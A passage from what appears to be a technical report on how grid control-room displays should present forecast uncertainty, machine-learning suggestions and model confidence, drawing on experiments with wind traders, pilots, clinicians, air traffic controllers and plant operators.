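The arithmetic shows what an interval is worth to someone who uses it perfectly. A forecasting group in the International Energy Agency's wind research programme, IEA Wind, built a game to see how people use one. *Forecast Games and Experiments Initiative* (Möhrlen and Fleischhut, 2020) describes the first version, in which players sold the next day's output of a 100-megawatt offshore wind farm. Turbines shut down to prevent damage when the wind reaches about 25 metres per second, so a storm can cut the whole farm's output from full power to zero.

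Players could sell all or half of the output. Selling all of it earned €5,000 if the turbines kept running and lost €5,000 if they shut down. Selling half earned €2,500 if they kept running and nothing if they shut down. Selling all of it therefore earned more on average when the chance of a shutdown was below one in three.

In each of 12 cases, players first saw three point forecasts of power and one of wind speed, and made a choice. They then saw fan charts, which showed nine percentiles of wind speed and of power from an ensemble of 75 forecasts, and could change their choice. The 120 players changed 18% of their decisions, and 91% of the players changed at least one. With the fan charts they took fewer risks, chose correctly more often and earned slightly more. The two best players earned €27,500 with the fan charts, compared with €25,000 for the best player without them.

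Players' earnings also varied less with the fans. *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty* (Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the range covering the middle half of earnings was 33% narrower. For a control room this may matter more than the small gain in income, because the night shift would be more likely to make the same decision as the day shift.

The fans helped more in some cases than in others. Bessa reports that, of 105 players from the energy industry, 48% changed their minds in one case but fewer than a quarter did in most of the others. In another case the fan showed little uncertainty, and players wrongly took that as a sign that the turbines would keep running. A narrow band can make people more confident than a line with no band would.

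The game is limited evidence for three reasons. Players always saw the fans second, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. They were also anonymous and heard about the game through IEA Wind's own workshop and network, where people probably already liked this kind of forecast. And the group's stated aim was to demonstrate the value of ensembles, while Möhrlen's company supplied the ones in the game. She and Fleischhut said that it was not yet a structured experiment. *Behavioural decision-making Experiments in weather-driven Energy Systems* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Giebel, 2022) sets out a better design, in which each player makes 20 decisions with point forecasts and 20 with fans, in random order, and rates their confidence each time.

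### The edge of the band as a trigger

US utilities sometimes switch off power lines in high winds because a tree blown onto a line can start a wildfire. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) gave 923 members of the public a simplified version of this decision across three experiments. Each chart showed wind speed over the past hour and a 50% interval for the next hour, and winds of 50 miles an hour or more were dangerous. A correct decision earned 5 cents, switching off always cost 2 cents, and leaving the line on in a dangerous wind cost 10 cents. With these payoffs, switching off earns more on average once the chance of dangerous wind passes 35%.

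In earlier work on the same task, people switched off more readily when they saw a 95% interval than a 50% one. Fygenson and colleagues suggest that readers use a shortcut, such as acting when the band crosses the limit. The top of a 50% interval is the 75th percentile, so it reaches the limit when the chance of dangerous wind is 25%, while the top of a 95% interval reaches it when the chance is 2.5%. Whoever picks the width of the band therefore sets, perhaps unknowingly, an action threshold for everyone who uses the shortcut.

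It would be better to choose the interval's width to suit the decision. In the reserve example, the 90% interval works well because its upper edge is exactly where the operator should stop buying. At the prices in the wildfire game, the right threshold is the 65th percentile, which is the upper edge of a 30% interval. If operators make both kinds of decision from one chart, the designer can mark a line for each.

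Fygenson and colleagues report that in a similar study, *Decisions in the Balance*, forecast formats had similar effects on experienced grid operators and lay people, but the operators tolerated much less risk. A band that makes lay people act at about the right time could therefore make operators act too early.

Some charts in the 2026 experiments also carried a note on how confident the forecasters were. "High" confidence had little effect. "Low" confidence made people switch off more often when the chart put the chance of dangerous wind at 25%, but less often when it put the chance at 50% or 75%. The "low" note seems to have made people less sure of whatever decision the chart supported, even when that was to switch off. If engineers trust a forecast less than usual, widening the interval is probably safer than adding a note, because a wider interval shows how much worse conditions could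 get.

Replacing the words with colours mostly had a similar effect, but people read red, yellow and green as levels of danger even more than as levels of uncertainty. If a display uses these colours to show confidence, operators may treat an uncertain forecast of a calm day as a hazard. Showing risk by transparency has the opposite problem. *Transparent Risks* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer people chose to evacuate when maps did this, whatever the colour, and that bold borders only partly corrected the effect.

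### A whole day on one chart

Operators mostly need more than one hour of a forecast, and formats differ most in how they handle time.

| Format | Decision it suits | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| One band | Whether a limit is within reach at a given hour | Values outside the band can't happen |
| Fan of several bands | How much cover to buy for a given hour | An edge of the fan is a path the day could follow |
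| Single probability | Whether to act on one named event | The figure also applies to a longer period or a different limit |
| Scenario lines from an ensemble | Batteries, start-up times and steep changes in output | The lines drawn are the only possibilities |

Bessa and colleagues highlight how operators can misread a fan chart. Each interval applies only to its own hour, so a day on which demand sat at its 95th percentile every hour would be very unusual. Operators can also wrongly assume that a 90% interval at each of 24 hours gives a 90% chance that the whole day stays inside. If the errors in different hours were unrelated, that chance would be 0.9 to the power of 24, or about 8%. Real errors tend to last for several hours, so the true figure is between 8% and 90%, but the fan chart doesn't show where. Forecasters can instead draw a wider band that has a stated chance of containing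 the entire demand curve.

Adding up hourly intervals can also mislead operators. Suppose an operator wants a battery to cover forecast errors over four evening hours, and in each hour the 95th percentile is 500 megawatts above the forecast. Setting aside 2,000 megawatt-hours is right if an error in the first hour always carries on through the other three. If the errors are unrelated and follow bell curves, 1,000 is enough. With scenario lines, software can add up the four hours along each line and rank the totals, without assuming how the errors are connected. Adding up the intervals of several wind farms causes the same problem.

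### One number for a pilot's route

The weather display in a small aircraft typically shows a radar picture of rain. The picture is five to seven minutes old when it arrives and isn't replaced for another five to seven minutes, so a pilot may be looking at weather from 14 minutes ago. Pilots often treat the picture as live, and they have to work out for themselves where the storm will be when they get there.

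Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, added one number to the radar display, the probability that a route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. She compared radar alone with three versions of this aid. One was about as accurate as current forecasting, one about as accurate as forecasting may soon become, and one more accurate than forecasters could achieve without a major technical advance. People made better decisions with the aid than with radar alone, and their decisions improved as its accuracy increased. Their confidence also matched their results more closely.

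This format solves the problem of the fan because the software has already combined the minute-to-minute risk into one figure for the whole route. But a pilot who wants to know about the next 90 minutes needs another calculation. A grid operator might similarly see "chance that wind output falls by more than 1,000 megawatts before 21:00: 15%", which helps with a decision that comes up every evening but not with one that nobody foresaw.

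Parmar also cites an experiment by Beringer and Ball, in which pilots with sharper radar images looked at them longer and were more likely to fly on, believing they could pass between the storm cells. The extra detail seems to have made them overconfident. A demand curve drawn to the nearest megawatt every five minutes could easily have the same effect in a control room.

### Operators who want one number

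Many players of the wind game asked for a best guess drawn inside the bands. They have a good case, because an operator has to enter one figure in a schedule, and Möhrlen and colleagues note that the energy management software in control rooms can only work with a single figure.

The usual best guess in a forecast is an average, which can be a value that will never occur. If a 100-megawatt wind farm has a 40% chance of shutting down in a storm and will otherwise run at full power, its average forecast is 60 megawatts, but it will produce either 100 megawatts or none. A single number that fits the decision is more useful, such as "hold 500 megawatts of reserve", with the interval available to anyone who wants to check it.

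Bessa and colleagues accept that an ensemble with a very wide spread can confuse people and add to their mental load, and they advise showing only as many lines as the user needs. They also cite experiments in which graphics worked no better than plain text. But leaving the uncertainty out doesn't spare people the effort of estimating it. In laboratory studies that Bessa and colleagues review, people who saw only a point forecast made up their own margin for error, and it tended to be too cautious.

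A vendor can avoid misses by widening the interval, and operators are right to be suspicious of a forecast that can't be wrong. Counting how often the outcome falls inside the interval shows when it is too wide, since a 90% interval that contains the outcome 99 times in 100 is as faulty as one that contains it 80 times. On the example evening, if the vendor passed off a 99% interval as a 90% one, the operator would buy about 280 megawatts too much reserve, costing about $5,700 an hour.

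### What control rooms have done

Probabilistic forecasts for wind and solar power have been available since about 2005, but IEA Wind (2021) reported only superficial interest from users and little adoption. Using surveys from 2011 and 2016, IEA Wind (2017) reported that 70% of people knew something about them and 25% used them. The users were mostly on islands or in countries where wind supplied a large part of the power, so forecast errors could hurt them most.

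The best-documented uses of forecast uncertainty are in setting reserve. By 2017, according to Bessa and colleagues, ERCOT was adjusting one kind of reserve daily with a rule that accounted for forecast uncertainty, and Spain's grid operator was using a probabilistic method for another kind. Hydro-Québec modelled its wind forecast errors for 1 to 48 hours ahead and found that this reduced both the reserve it needed and the risk of running short. In all three cases, software turned the probabilities into an amount of reserve, so operators didn't have to read a fan chart. These successes therefore provide little evidence about whether operators could read one.

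There is less evidence on displays for the operators themselves. A European project proposed showing forecast uncertainty on a map, so that operators could see at once which areas were hard to predict, and tried it for the grid in eastern Germany. Bessa and colleagues thought such graphical tools had influenced operators more than other uses of uncertainty had, but they gave no measurements. *Communicating warnings for extreme events* (Möhrlen, 2021) describes a warning system for storm shutdowns, built for a grid operator with a lot of wind power. The system addresses the same danger as the wind game.

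### Once the error record is on the screen

A designer could print a line under the evening demand forecast such as "Last 200 evenings: 181 inside the band, 10 above, 9 below." On an ordinary evening, an operator who sees this record probably gains nothing from also being told that the forecast comes from a learned model, because a forecast from physical equations with the same record would call for the same 500 megawatts of reserve. None of the experiments put a source label next to an error record, so this is untested.

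The record doesn't help on an evening unlike any of the 200, and then it matters how the band was made. Bessa and colleagues show two fans for the same Spanish wind farm on the same day. One came from a statistical method fitted to past data, and the other, which was wider, came from a physics-based weather ensemble. They say this is because even a long history contains too few extreme events for a statistical method to learn much about them, while a physical ensemble can produce conditions that nobody has recorded. They conclude that a reader has to know what data a fan is based on.

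Operators can no longer assume that scenario lines come from a physics model, because learned models such as GenCast also produce them. A label that only names the source wouldn't tell operators which extremes are missing from the model's training data. A label such as "Fitted to ten winters, none colder than −5 °C" is more useful, and a warning on the night when conditions fall outside that range is better still.

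The tool's name and version should stay beside the record, which must restart whenever the version changes. The vendor can test the new version on the same 200 evenings, if none of them was in its training data, and label the new counts "tested on past evenings". Until then, the record should stay empty, because the old counts describe a different version.

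## Presenting suggested setpoints and actions

Ice on an aircraft's wing and ice on its tail can require nearly opposite responses, and a pilot on approach has little time to work out which it is. In a simulator experiment on icing, 27 pilots flew 20 approaches each. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the aircraft's condition, and nine had a command display that showed which response to make.

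Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice better. With inaccurate information, they did worse than pilots who had no aid. The loss was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar kinds of icing. The experimenters concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, which no learned model is, status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the research programme that the aid belonged to. The programme's engineers explored neural networks as a way to estimate the effect of ice from changes in how the aircraft flew.

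### A diagnosis or an instruction

For the line between Alder and Birch, a status message might read "415 megawatts expected at 17:30, limit 400", while a command might read "Raise Birch to 250 megawatts". An operator who gets only the status message has to choose an action and will probably look at the flows and available generators first, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake in the message. An operator who gets the command can carry it out without looking at anything else.

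Whether a command or a status message is better depends largely on how often the tool is right. Suppose a correct command saves $1,000 compared with having no tool, and a correct status message saves $800 because the operator takes longer to act on it. A wrong command costs $3,000, while a wrong status message costs $1,200 because operators catch some of the mistakes. With these invented figures, the command is worth more on average only if the tool is right more than 90% of the time. The command loses money if the tool is right less than 75% of the time, and the status message loses money below 60%.

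A learned model's accuracy could cross these thresholds from one day to the next. If it is right 97% of the time on ordinary days, a command gains $880 on average and a status message gains $740. In a storm unlike anything in the training data, it might be right only 70% of the time, and each command would then lose $200 on average while each status message would still gain $200. A site could therefore show commands in ordinary conditions and only the diagnosis while an out-of-range warning is active. That would need testing first, because operators would lose the instruction when they were busiest.

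An experiment with clinicians gives some support to the command. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians decide, in a limited time, whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They had no support in some cases, a computer summary of the patient's information in others, and the summary plus a recommendation in the rest. They made correct decisions more often with the summary and recommendation than with no support, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone was not clearly better than no support, but its results also didn't differ significantly from those of the summary with a recommendation. Neither kind of support made the clinicians slower.

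The pilots got either a diagnosis or an instruction. The clinicians who got a recommendation also had the information to check it against, and the recommendation came at the end of the case, when many had already formed a view. So the two results are compatible, and together they favour showing both, with the diagnosis first: "415 megawatts expected at 17:30, limit 400. Raising Birch to 250 brings it to 385." Some clinicians liked having a recommendation to check their decision against, while others thought it lacked nuance or could bias them.

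### Advice in terms operators don't use

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a tool called ACAT in a replica of a grid control room at PNNL. ACAT suggests changes to the grid that would prevent the violations that contingency analysis predicts. Its developers simulated a grid under many patterns of load and generation. For a new problem, an algorithm compares the grid's present state with known stable states and works out steps to reach one of them. A neural network then checks whether those steps would cause new violations. The operator reads the steps as text on a large monitor and is free to ignore them.

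The journal paper is more useful for its method than for its results, because only one person took part. He worked through seven scenarios on a standard test network with 118 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. He did each scenario both with ACAT and with only the operating manual, on different days. He could test a solution on one console before applying it on another that stood in for the real grid. The researchers timed him, monitored his heartbeat, and scored how much he changed on the grid and what violations remained. After each trial he filled in questionnaires on trust and workload.

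A steadier interval between heartbeats suggests more mental effort. By this measure, his workload was higher with ACAT in three of the six scenarios with usable data, higher by some of the indicators in a fourth, and lower in one. The workload questionnaires showed little difference. He averaged about nine minutes on those six scenarios with ACAT and a little under eight without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

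In a scenario with a lost transformer, his penalty score for changes to the grid was 182 with ACAT and 369 without. Wenskovitch and colleagues took this as a sign that the tool had helped. But he had already solved that scenario without ACAT, and when he repeated it without the tool, his score also fell, to 285.

His complaints were more informative than his scores. ACAT gave bus numbers instead of substation names, so he had to translate its advice. It often suggested load shedding (cutting off customers), which is an operator's last resort, and he solved every scenario without shedding load. It left out common remedies such as switching lines or starting an idle power plant. He said it took longer to interpret ACAT's advice than to solve the problem himself, and he avoided the tool in many scenarios. In five of the seven scenarios, he rated his trust in ACAT about one point lower on a five-point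 scale than his trust in the manual.

In the companion conference paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) also report on a single participant, a research engineer with a doctorate who had worked for several utilities, and the paper does not add a second person's opinion. They found no reliable difference in performance.

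Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, later ran experiments with operations engineering staff. In 57% of scenarios, a person with the tool solved the problem with no more change to generation than a person alone. In the other 43%, the person alone did better. The person with the tool beat the tool alone in 83% of scenarios, which suggests that the staff improved on the tool's advice more reliably than the tool helped the staff.

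Replacing bus numbers with names is a small job. Fixing the load-shedding problem takes a little more work, but the trial's manual listed which actions an operator may take for each severity of violation, so a program could hold back any suggestion that the manual doesn't yet allow. Neither fix involves labeling the source of the advice, and knowing that it came from a learned model didn't help the participant find the substation.

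### Several plans instead of one

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has put a tool called GridOptions into its control room. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how it looks for ways to relieve overloaded lines by reconfiguring substations, which sends power along different paths without the cost of changing generation. It calculates the flows for all the relevant configurations and picks out plans that are good in different ways. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue that showing operators evidence for and against several options draws on their expertise and reduces the over-reliance and under-reliance that come with a single suggestion to accept or reject.

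GridOptions' developers call it AI, but they describe fast physical calculation followed by optimisation. By the test used for the inventory, it may not need a source label. Operators' experience with it is therefore evidence about lists of options, not about learned models.

For the Birch problem, such a list might look like this, with invented figures.

| Plan | Alder–Birch flow at 17:30 (limit 400 MW) | Extra cost per hour | Main drawback |
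|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 415 MW | None | Over the limit |
| Raise the gas unit at Birch by 40 MW | 385 MW | $1,800 | Less reserve for the evening peak |
| Switch lines at Alder | 370 MW | None | Another line rises to 96% of its limit |
| Pay a factory at Birch to cut 24 MW | 397 MW | $2,500 | Needs 20 minutes' notice, leaves 3 MW of margin |

The row for taking no action is the status message, and the operator can compare the other rows with it. An operator who knows that a storm is heading for the other line will avoid the third plan, even though it is free and reduces the flow the most. If a program had shown only its top-ranked plan, the operator could have rejected it but would have had to find a replacement alone.

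Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each did 11 small tasks with it. Four finished without help, two had a question about the last tasks, two needed help more often, and nobody failed. Their trust score was 69 out of 100. Three of the eight then used the tool more freely and rated its usability at 92 out of 100 and their workload at 0.

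These scores are good, and they come from actual operators, which is rare. But the researchers had picked two of the three operators because they had done so well on the tasks, and TenneT employs some of the researchers. A workload of zero in a test session is also weak evidence of the workload on a busy evening. Most importantly, the evaluation didn't test whether the operators would notice a poor plan, because nobody gave them one.

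The order in which the three operators worked is worth copying. They first looked at what would happen with no new action, then found the overloaded hours and lines, and only then opened the list of plans. The physicians in the chest X-ray study seem to have anchored on the suggested answer, and an operator who has just studied the overload is less likely to do that.

GridOptions covers the next 24 hours, so its users usually have time to read a list of plans, but an operator with 15 minutes to prevent a voltage collapse may just take the first one. Ranking the plans makes that more likely, and the top plan then works as a command, even though alternatives are listed below it. If the tool has to rank them, the heading should name the measure, such as "cheapest first".

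A list can also look more complete than it is. Programs commonly produce such lists with an evolutionary search. On data from a heavily congested day on the Dutch grid, an exact method found plans with little switching that an evolutionary search had missed. NESO reviewed tools that suggest actions and found that none yet handled thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale. A plan that relieves an overloaded line could therefore push a voltage out of bounds, so each list should name the limits that the program checked. NESO also judged that the tools' user interfaces were not developed enough for control rooms.

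Operators may want to change a plan instead of choosing one. Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, built a prototype in which the operator edits a suggested plan and the program optimises again around the edit. An operator could forbid switching at one substation, for example, because a crew is working there. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, from Delft University of Technology, argues more broadly that advice in control rooms should go both ways between operator and tool, since operators have information that the tool lacks.

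### Setpoints in a simulated chemical plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe an experiment using a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. After an hour's training, 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, dealt with three equipment failures. One group had paper procedures and unsorted alarms, a second had paper procedures and alarms sorted by priority, a third had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had AI support.

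The AI support used two models. The first, based mainly on the plant's physical equations, identified the likely fault and gave a range for the remedy, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour into the methanol tank. The second, a learned model, then picked a value, such as 5.6. If that value fell outside the range, the first model's advice took precedence.

One comparison from this project had 48 participants, 23 without the AI support and 25 with it. The supported group reacted faster and performed better overall in the two simpler scenarios, but the groups didn't differ significantly in the most complicated one. Total workload on the questionnaire was about the same, although the supported group was less frustrated. Their average heart rate was also lower, but the difference was only borderline significant.

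During each scenario, the researchers asked participants what was happening, what they planned to do and what they expected next. People with AI support scored lower overall than those without it, though not significantly lower on planning. But the two groups rated their own awareness similarly afterwards. It seems people can lose track of a plant without noticing. If so, asking operators whether a tool keeps them informed won't reveal the problem.

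The participants were students, and an operator with ten years at one plant might lose less awareness. No scenario required the participants to continue after the tool failed, which is when the lost awareness would matter. The researchers suggested using the tool only when operators have no time for the ordinary procedure. That rule is sensible in principle, but an operator who rarely uses a tool won't be quick with it in an emergency.

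Amazu and colleagues also observed how participants used the suggestions. Several didn't notice new suggestions right away, and some skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they saw that time was running out. The worst problems occurred when participants followed the procedures and the AI together. They thought the two overlapping sources conflicted, and then gave up on the AI.

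A site can put the suggested value into the procedure itself, so that the operator has one set of instructions. Step 4 would read "Set nitrogen flow by hand, allowed range 4 to 7, suggested 5.6". If the tool is out of service, the same step appears without the suggested value.

### Before or after the operator's own decision

GridOptions shows its suggestions only when the operator opens it, while the formaldehyde plant's suggestions appeared unasked. Mastrianni and colleagues review several experiments on this choice. People who have to commit to their own answer before seeing the advice accept the advice less often, whether it is right or wrong, and find the system less useful. In one experiment, people under time pressure decided faster and about as accurately when they saw the advice first. In another, people who saw a wrong prediction at the start moved away from it more readily when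 they had more time. The participants in these two experiments were not experts in the tasks.

The time available to act is probably the best guide to when a control room screen should show a suggestion. A plan for tonight's reserve can stay behind a button until the operator has looked at the forecast. An operator who has minutes to relieve a severe overload should see the suggestion without asking. For cases in between, the screen can keep the suggested action one click away but should show the diagnosis immediately, because operators won't ask for a solution to a problem they don't know about.

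Some decisions can't wait for an operator to act on a suggestion, even one that appears unasked, so the grid company lets the program act. Swissgrid (2026), which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, uses an AI tool that decides how much control energy the grid needs, picks the most economical offers and activates them. Control energy is power that suppliers add or withdraw at short notice to balance supply and demand. The control room operators keep an overview and check regularly. They have no suggestions to accept, so they need a status display that shows what the tool has activated in the last 15 minutes and what it predicts the grid will need next, and gives them a way to take over.

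### The operator's own way of doing it, and reasons

Controllers in the MUFASA study sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions, but they accepted them more often than other people's. This gave researchers the idea of training a model on each controller's habits. The European project MAHALO tried this, and *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the results.

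The study had 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that suggested one heading change for each conflict. The suggestion was based on the controller's own style, the group's typical style, or a program that optimised for safe separation and short detours without accounting for controllers' preferences. The researchers also varied how much explanation came with the suggestion. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line for the new heading. The next level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the highest also added a sentence giving the distance at which the aircraft would pass.

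Controllers did not consistently favour advice in their own style. In one Italian scenario, they agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal or group advice. In one Swedish scenario, they preferred the personal and group advice, and in the other, the personal and optimised advice. Part of the problem was that most controllers varied their own solutions, leaving little consistent style to learn. The personal models had too few training examples, and the researchers ended up constructing the personal advice by analysing each controller's patterns.

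The distance between the aircraft explained more of how controllers responded. Controllers must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart, and each prefers some margin beyond that. The target distance in the optimised advice was about seven miles in Italy and more than ten in Sweden. Controllers whose own preferred distance was close to the target generally responded better to the advice.

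Overall, more explanation did not raise acceptance or agreement, and if anything slightly lowered them. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, the nine controllers whose margins were close to the advised one typically left the distance as it was, while the other nine typically changed it by about 2.6 miles. The sentence about distance had made it easy for the second group to see that they disagreed. The researchers ran many comparisons on small groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But they are right that an explanation should help a person decide whether the advice suits the situation, since sometimes it doesn't.

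A manager who adds explanations to raise acceptance may find that they don't, or that they do so for the wrong reason. According to the review by Mastrianni and colleagues, an explanation can raise clinicians' confidence in a system even when they think the explanation is poor. Explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong advice in some studies and increased it in others.

The kind of reason given for a suggestion seems to matter. A program can list the inputs that most influenced the suggestion, such as "demand at Birch, time of day, wind at Alder", but this does little to help an operator judge it, because the list would look much the same beside a bad suggestion. A reason is easier to test if it gives a number and a consequence, such as "Without this change, 415 megawatts at 17:30", or the point at which the advice would change, such as "Not needed if demand at Birch stays below 1,180 megawatts".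 An operator who has just heard that a factory at Birch is closing early can use that last reason to reject the suggestion.

The controllers in MAHALO could also edit the advice before carrying it out, for instance by adding five degrees to the heading. They could not reject it outright until the researchers added that option for the Swedish half of the study. Control rooms should offer both options, so that an operator who would accept 240 megawatts but not the suggested 250 can change the setpoint instead of rejecting the advice.

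### Drawing the safe range

The diagram in MAHALO came from earlier work at Delft on displays that draw the limits of safe action. It is a ring around the aircraft that covers every heading and speed the aircraft can fly. Each nearby aircraft blocks out a triangle of headings and speeds that would eventually bring the two too close. If the suggested heading lies outside the triangles, the controller can see that it is safe without knowing how the program found it.

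Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, tested whether such a diagram helps people catch bad advice. Sixteen students and staff, none of them professional controllers, supervised automation that showed each piece of advice for 30 seconds and then carried it out unless they objected. In some runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong. All participants had the diagram, and half could also click on a triangle to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle.

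In complex traffic, participants with highlighting were significantly better at identifying which aircraft had the fault and what kind it was. They were not significantly better at rejecting the wrong advice. Three of the 16 participants rejected nearly all of it, and two accepted all of it.

Participants sometimes accepted advice about an aircraft and then did something else, partly because of the design of the buttons. They could steer the aircraft themselves only after responding to the advice. Many wanted to steer, so they pressed "accept", which was conveniently placed above "reject". A control room screen should have a separate button for taking manual control, or its records will count such cases as agreement.

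The other lesson is that a drawing of the limits is a better check on a suggestion when the two use different measurements and different programs. The faulty position reports went into both the diagram and the advice, so a wrong suggestion could lie in space that the diagram showed as clear. A participant could catch the error only by noticing that a triangle didn't point at its aircraft on the radar. The same would happen on a grid if the suggestion and the drawing of the limits both relied on a failed meter.

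A screen can show a suggested setpoint against the range that keeps the lines within their limits. Suppose that each extra megawatt from the gas unit at Birch takes 0.75 megawatts off the Alder–Birch line. To bring the flow from 415 megawatts to 400, the unit has to go up by at least 20 megawatts, from 210 to 230. Above 270, another line out of Birch would overload. The screen can draw a bar for the unit's output, with the range from 230 to 270 shaded and a mark at the suggested 250. If the model had suggested 215, the mark would sit outside the shading, and the operator would see at once that it was too low. The network equations that grid operators already use can supply both limits, so the check doesn't depend on the learned model.

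The bar shows only the limits included in the calculation. If the program doesn't check voltages, a setpoint in the middle of the shading may still be a bad one. A shaded range also makes it easier for operators to choose something other than the suggested setpoint. Borst and colleagues saw this as a dilemma, because people who can see every safe action are more likely to disagree with any single piece of advice. For a control room this is mostly a benefit, because an operator who has a good reason to pick 240 can do so and still keep the line within its limit.

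### The form and the source label

None of these experiments varied both the source label and the form of the suggestion, so the effects of label and form can only be compared indirectly. That comparison suggests that form matters more. Pilots did worse with a wrong aid than with no aid, especially when the aid gave commands. In the labelling experiments, the source label alone seemed to change decisions very little. The ACAT participant complained about names and load shedding, and the MAHALO controllers complained about distance. The icing experiment had only nine pilots in each group, and the students at the simulated plant had an hour of practice, so the size of these effects in a working control room is unknown.

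A site with a limited budget should therefore spend it first on letting operators check each suggestion against a limit from an independent source. With that check, it matters much less whether a neural network or a rule produced the number. When the site can't offer a check, as with a learned diagnosis of a fault that no instrument measures directly, the source label matters more, and the diagnosis should come without an instruction.

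The source label is also more useful when it covers only the learned part of a suggestion. At the formaldehyde plant, the screen could show "Nitrogen flow: 4 to 7 (plant equations), 5.6 (learned)". An operator who has found the learned value too low on cold mornings can then set 6 instead and stay within the range the equations allow.

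## Showing how sure the model is of a suggestion

A screen can show "Chance that this will work: 70%" beside the advice to raise the gas unit at Birch to 250 megawatts. Engineers can measure how often a tool is right overall by counting past successes, but tonight's suggestion has not been tried yet, so the model has to estimate its chance of working. The operator needs some reason to believe that estimate.

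### Where the figure comes from

A learned model that picks between possible answers usually calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each and proposes the one with the highest score. A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean the answer has a 90% chance of being right, even if the display shows it as "90%". Neural networks tend to score their answers too high. Training adjusts a network to reduce a measure of error, and that measure keeps falling as the scores move closer to 0 and 1, even after the network gets nearly all its training examples right.

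A model is calibrated when its stated chances match the results, so that about 80% of the suggestions marked 80% work. An engineer can check this by grouping past suggestions by stated chance and counting how many in each group worked. The table shows this check for 500 invented suggestions.

| Stated chance | Suggestions | Worked | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 29 | 58% | 2 points |
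| 70% | 100 | 66 | 66% | 4 points |
| 80% | 150 | 108 | 72% | 8 points |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points |

This model is overconfident, especially when its confidence is highest. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 9.4 percentage points, with each group of similarly confident suggestions weighted by its size. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

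A model's stated chances can be wrong by several percentage points. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on Australian weather records to predict whether it would rain the next day, and its expected calibration error was 8.9 points. They then corrected it with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the frequency observed at about that score in past data and never gives a higher score a lower replacement. The error fell to 0.8 points. The share of days the model predicted correctly barely changed, from 79.5% to 79.7%, so the correction made the stated chances more accurate without improving the rain-or-no-rain predictions.

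Nizri and colleagues could set aside about 14,500 days for validation, but a control room may collect only a few dozen suggestions a month. As with forecast intervals, telling a badly calibrated model from an unlucky one takes a long record. The 50 failures in 200 in the bottom row of the table are enough to show poor calibration, because a calibrated model would average 20.

The records can also make the model look better than it is. When an operator declines a suggestion, nobody sees whether it would have worked, so a count of accepted suggestions leaves out those that looked wrong to an experienced operator. For many grid suggestions, engineers can check the declined action afterwards by using the network equations to calculate the flows it would have produced.

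### When a suggestion is worth following

Suppose that, compared with leaving things as they are, following a right suggestion gains 1 and following a wrong one loses 4. If a suggestion has probability p of being right, following it gains p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%.

The model in the table marked 200 suggestions 90%. An operator who trusts that figure and accepts them all expects to gain 0.5 from each, or 100 in all. Only 150 of them work, so the operator gains 150, loses 200 on the other 50, and ends up 50 worse off than someone who ignored the tool. The operator calculated correctly from a figure that was too high. After correction, the screen would show 75% and the operator would decline the suggestions.

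Underconfidence also leads to worse decisions. If the screen shows 70% confidence for suggestions that work 85% of the time, the operator declines them all and misses an average gain of 0.25 per suggestion.

Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence display useful. Most of its value comes from separating good suggestions from doubtful ones. Suppose an operator gains 1 point by following a suggestion that works and loses 4 by following one that fails. A tool that is right 81% of the time could print "81%" beside every suggestion and be perfectly calibrated, but the operator would then follow them all and gain 5 points over 100 suggestions. If the model could instead tell 60 suggestions with a 95% chance of working from 40 with a 60% chance, the operator would follow only the first 60, of which 57 would work, and gain 45 points.

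The 80% threshold also depends on what happens if the operator declines the suggestion. An operator whose own plan gains 0.6 on average should follow the tool only above 92%. But if the line will trip within minutes and doing nothing loses 3, any suggestion above 20% is worth following, including a 50% suggestion that would be a poor choice in normal conditions.

### Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change

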